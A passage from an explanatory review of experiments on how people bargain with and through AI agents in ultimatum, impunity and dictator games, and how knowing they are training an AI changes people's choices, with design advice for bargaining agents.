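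This supports that model only indirectly, because every agent in those experiments had a human beneficiary. To test whether the beneficiary matters, an experimenter would have to keep the machine and its offers the same and change only who gets the money.

### Acting through an agent

De Melo's group ran four online experiments on how people bargain through a machine. In the first three, participants played one ultimatum game and one impunity game, in which a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share. They divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. Some played directly, while others gave an agent complete instructions in advance. Participants believed they were facing either another person or another person's agent.

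In the fourth experiment, participants sold mobile phones to a stubborn buyer in up to six rounds. The table combines the results from the ultimatum and impunity games.

| Participants and measure | Played directly | Used an agent | Faced a person | Faced an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 197 proposers: average offer out of 20 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 198 responders: accepted an offer of 2 or 3 | 62% | 39% | 50% | 52% |
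| 300 responders: accepted an offer of 2 or 3 | 60% | 45% | 51% | 49% |
| 96 sellers: reached a deal | 44% | 23% | – | – |

People offered about one ticket less to an agent than to a person, even though the agent's earnings would also go to a person. They were more generous, and less willing to accept unfair offers, when they instructed an agent than when they played themselves.

Using or facing an agent had small effects on offers. Using one accounted for 2 percent of the variation in offers that the other factors left unexplained, and facing one accounted for 3 percent. By the same measure, using an agent accounted for 9 percent of the variation in acceptance in the second experiment and 3 percent in the third, which also had a strategy-method group. Whether a refusal could hurt the proposer had a much larger effect, accounting for 33 percent of the variation in offers. A designer would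 therefore probably make a larger error by getting the rules of the interaction wrong than by ignoring the difference between people and agents.

A script produced all of the opponents' replies and offers, and participants waited for a fictitious server to match them with somebody. Any participants who suspected this had little reason to treat the supposed person differently from the supposed agent, so the real difference in how people treat the two could be larger than the one measured.

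The third experiment helps explain why people became stricter when they used an agent. People in its strategy-method group also decided in advance, but without an agent. They accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers, close to the 45 percent among people who instructed an agent, so deciding in advance was enough to produce the effect. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to consider every case look for a consistent rule and fall back on a norm of fairness.

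This affects how designers should use the older data. Many estimates of acceptance thresholds, including Blanco's measurements of α, come from the strategy method. They may suit an agent that carries out a user's advance instructions better than one that makes offers to people who answer on the spot. If the second kind of agent relied on them, it would overestimate how much it must offer for people to accept.

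The phone negotiation is weaker evidence about fairness. Sellers who used an agent demanded 484 points out of 760 in their last offer, while those who bargained directly demanded 307. De Melo's group interprets this as resistance to an unfair buyer. But sellers did not know how much each deal was worth to the buyer, so they could not tell which division was equal. The results show that sellers who used an agent bargained harder, even though sellers without a deal got no lottery tickets.

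### What people consider appropriate for a machine

People may react differently to a machine because they hold it to a different standard. Niszczota and Antoniou measured these standards by asking participants how appropriate various choices were for a human and for a language model acting on someone's behalf. Participants rated choices on a four-point scale and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their condition. The researchers define a social norm as what people think others believe, and the bonus gave participants a reason to report that rather than their own opinions.

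In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated all 11 ways a dictator could split £10 in whole pounds. About half read that the dictator had delegated the decision to a language model. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate choice, but participants rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when the model chose it than when the human did. The largest difference, for a gift of £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, about what would result if three in ten people lowered their answer by one step.

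Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike ungenerous decisions by machines. The average difference was larger for gifts below half than above half, but the rating for an even split also fell by 0.20, almost as much as for £4. People therefore seem to object partly to delegating the decision at all, and a more generous machine would not remove that objection.

The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model than from a person. For offers above half, they rated refusing the model as more appropriate, by 0.12 to 0.17. The researchers suggest that people think a model acting for someone should not give away too much of that person's money. It may also seem rude to refuse a gift from a person but not from a machine.

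When a language model was the responder, participants rated its refusals about the same as a person's. The researchers take this to mean that people do not object to machines enforcing fairness, but the evidence for this is less firm. Participants rated refusing an offer of nothing 0.11 less appropriate for a model than for a person, and this difference was significant until the researchers corrected for testing 11 offers.

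These ratings can help a designer anticipate complaints, but they are a poor substitute for acceptance rates. Participants approved of refusing low offers equally whether a person or a model made them, but Dvorak's responders demanded more when the offer came from a language model.

### People who know they are training an AI

A designer could let an agent learn from its users' own choices instead of borrowing data. Treiman and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they know an agent is learning from them. Responders played 24 rounds, each with an offer of $1 to $6 out of $10. Those in the training condition read in the instructions that an AI would learn from their answers, and they saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They were not told how the AI would use the answers.

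The first experiment had 110 people in the training condition and 103 in a control condition. The training group expected to face the AI again in a later session, with a larger bonus. They refused significantly more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations based on the reported test statistic. They may simply have been trying to get better offers for themselves later.

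The second experiment added a condition in which only other people would face the trained AI. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. Personal gain is therefore not needed to produce the effect. Treiman and colleagues note that participants may still have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return.

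Refusing offers cost participants very little. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 reduced the expected bonus by about 0.6 cents. People with more to lose might change their behaviour less. The webcam picture could also have made participants in the training groups feel watched, though Barmettler and colleagues found no significant effect when they hid subjects' choices from the experimenter.

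Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended the work to five experiments. They found that people who had trained an AI still refused more unfair offers in a later session, even though the researchers told them that their answers would no longer be used for training. In a WashU press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), Kool describes this as an example of habit formation. He also cautions that participants may not have felt much obligation to make AI more ethical, and that the experiment may just have brought out their usual tendency to reject unfair offers.

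### How the purpose changes the data

The effect of training matters because an agent may learn from people who behave differently from those it will later serve. Suppose that in ordinary use people accept 3 units out of 10 with probability 0.85 and 4 units with probability 0.95. Offering 3 earns the agent 7 × 0.85 = 5.95 on average, and offering 4 earns 6 × 0.95 = 5.7, so 3 is the better offer. If people who know they are training the agent accept 3 units with probability only 0.7, that offer appears to earn 7 × 0.7 = 4.9, and the agent learns to offer 4.

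The fitted weights change too. If training a machine raises someone's acceptance threshold from 20 to 30 percent, the estimated weight α more than doubles. More training data of the same kind would make this higher estimate more precise but no closer to the estimate from ordinary play.

The better choice of data depends on the agent's purpose. To predict whether a customer will accept an offer, the designer needs choices from ordinary use. For an agent meant to follow the standard people want, their choices during training may be more informative, because they made them with the agent's future behaviour in mind. A designer who mixes the two kinds of data will not know whether the agent has learnt what people accept or what standard they want it to follow.

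### What a designer needs to measure afresh

For a bargaining agent, the most important new measurement is how often people accept each offer when they know that this machine made it and who will receive the money. The designer should collect live answers if users will answer live, and advance instructions if they will bargain through their own agents. The designer should also measure what people offer to the machine, because de Melo's participants gave less to agents but were no more willing to accept low offers from them.

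How an agent is presented and the country where it will operate may also matter. Evidence comes from trust games, in which one player takes a risk that pays off only if the other reciprocates. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports such an experiment with 400 people in the United States. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 397 people in Japan with 403 in the United States. When the partner was human, 68 percent of first players in Japan cooperated and 66 percent of second players reciprocated, much as in earlier results. Data on how people treat each other within two countries may therefore not show how differently they treat machines.

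If the agent will learn from its users, the designer also needs a randomly assigned comparison group whose answers do not train it. The difference between the groups shows how much users change their choices when told that they are training the agent. Members of the comparison group should not have trained such an agent before, since Treiman's participants still made changed choices in a later session.
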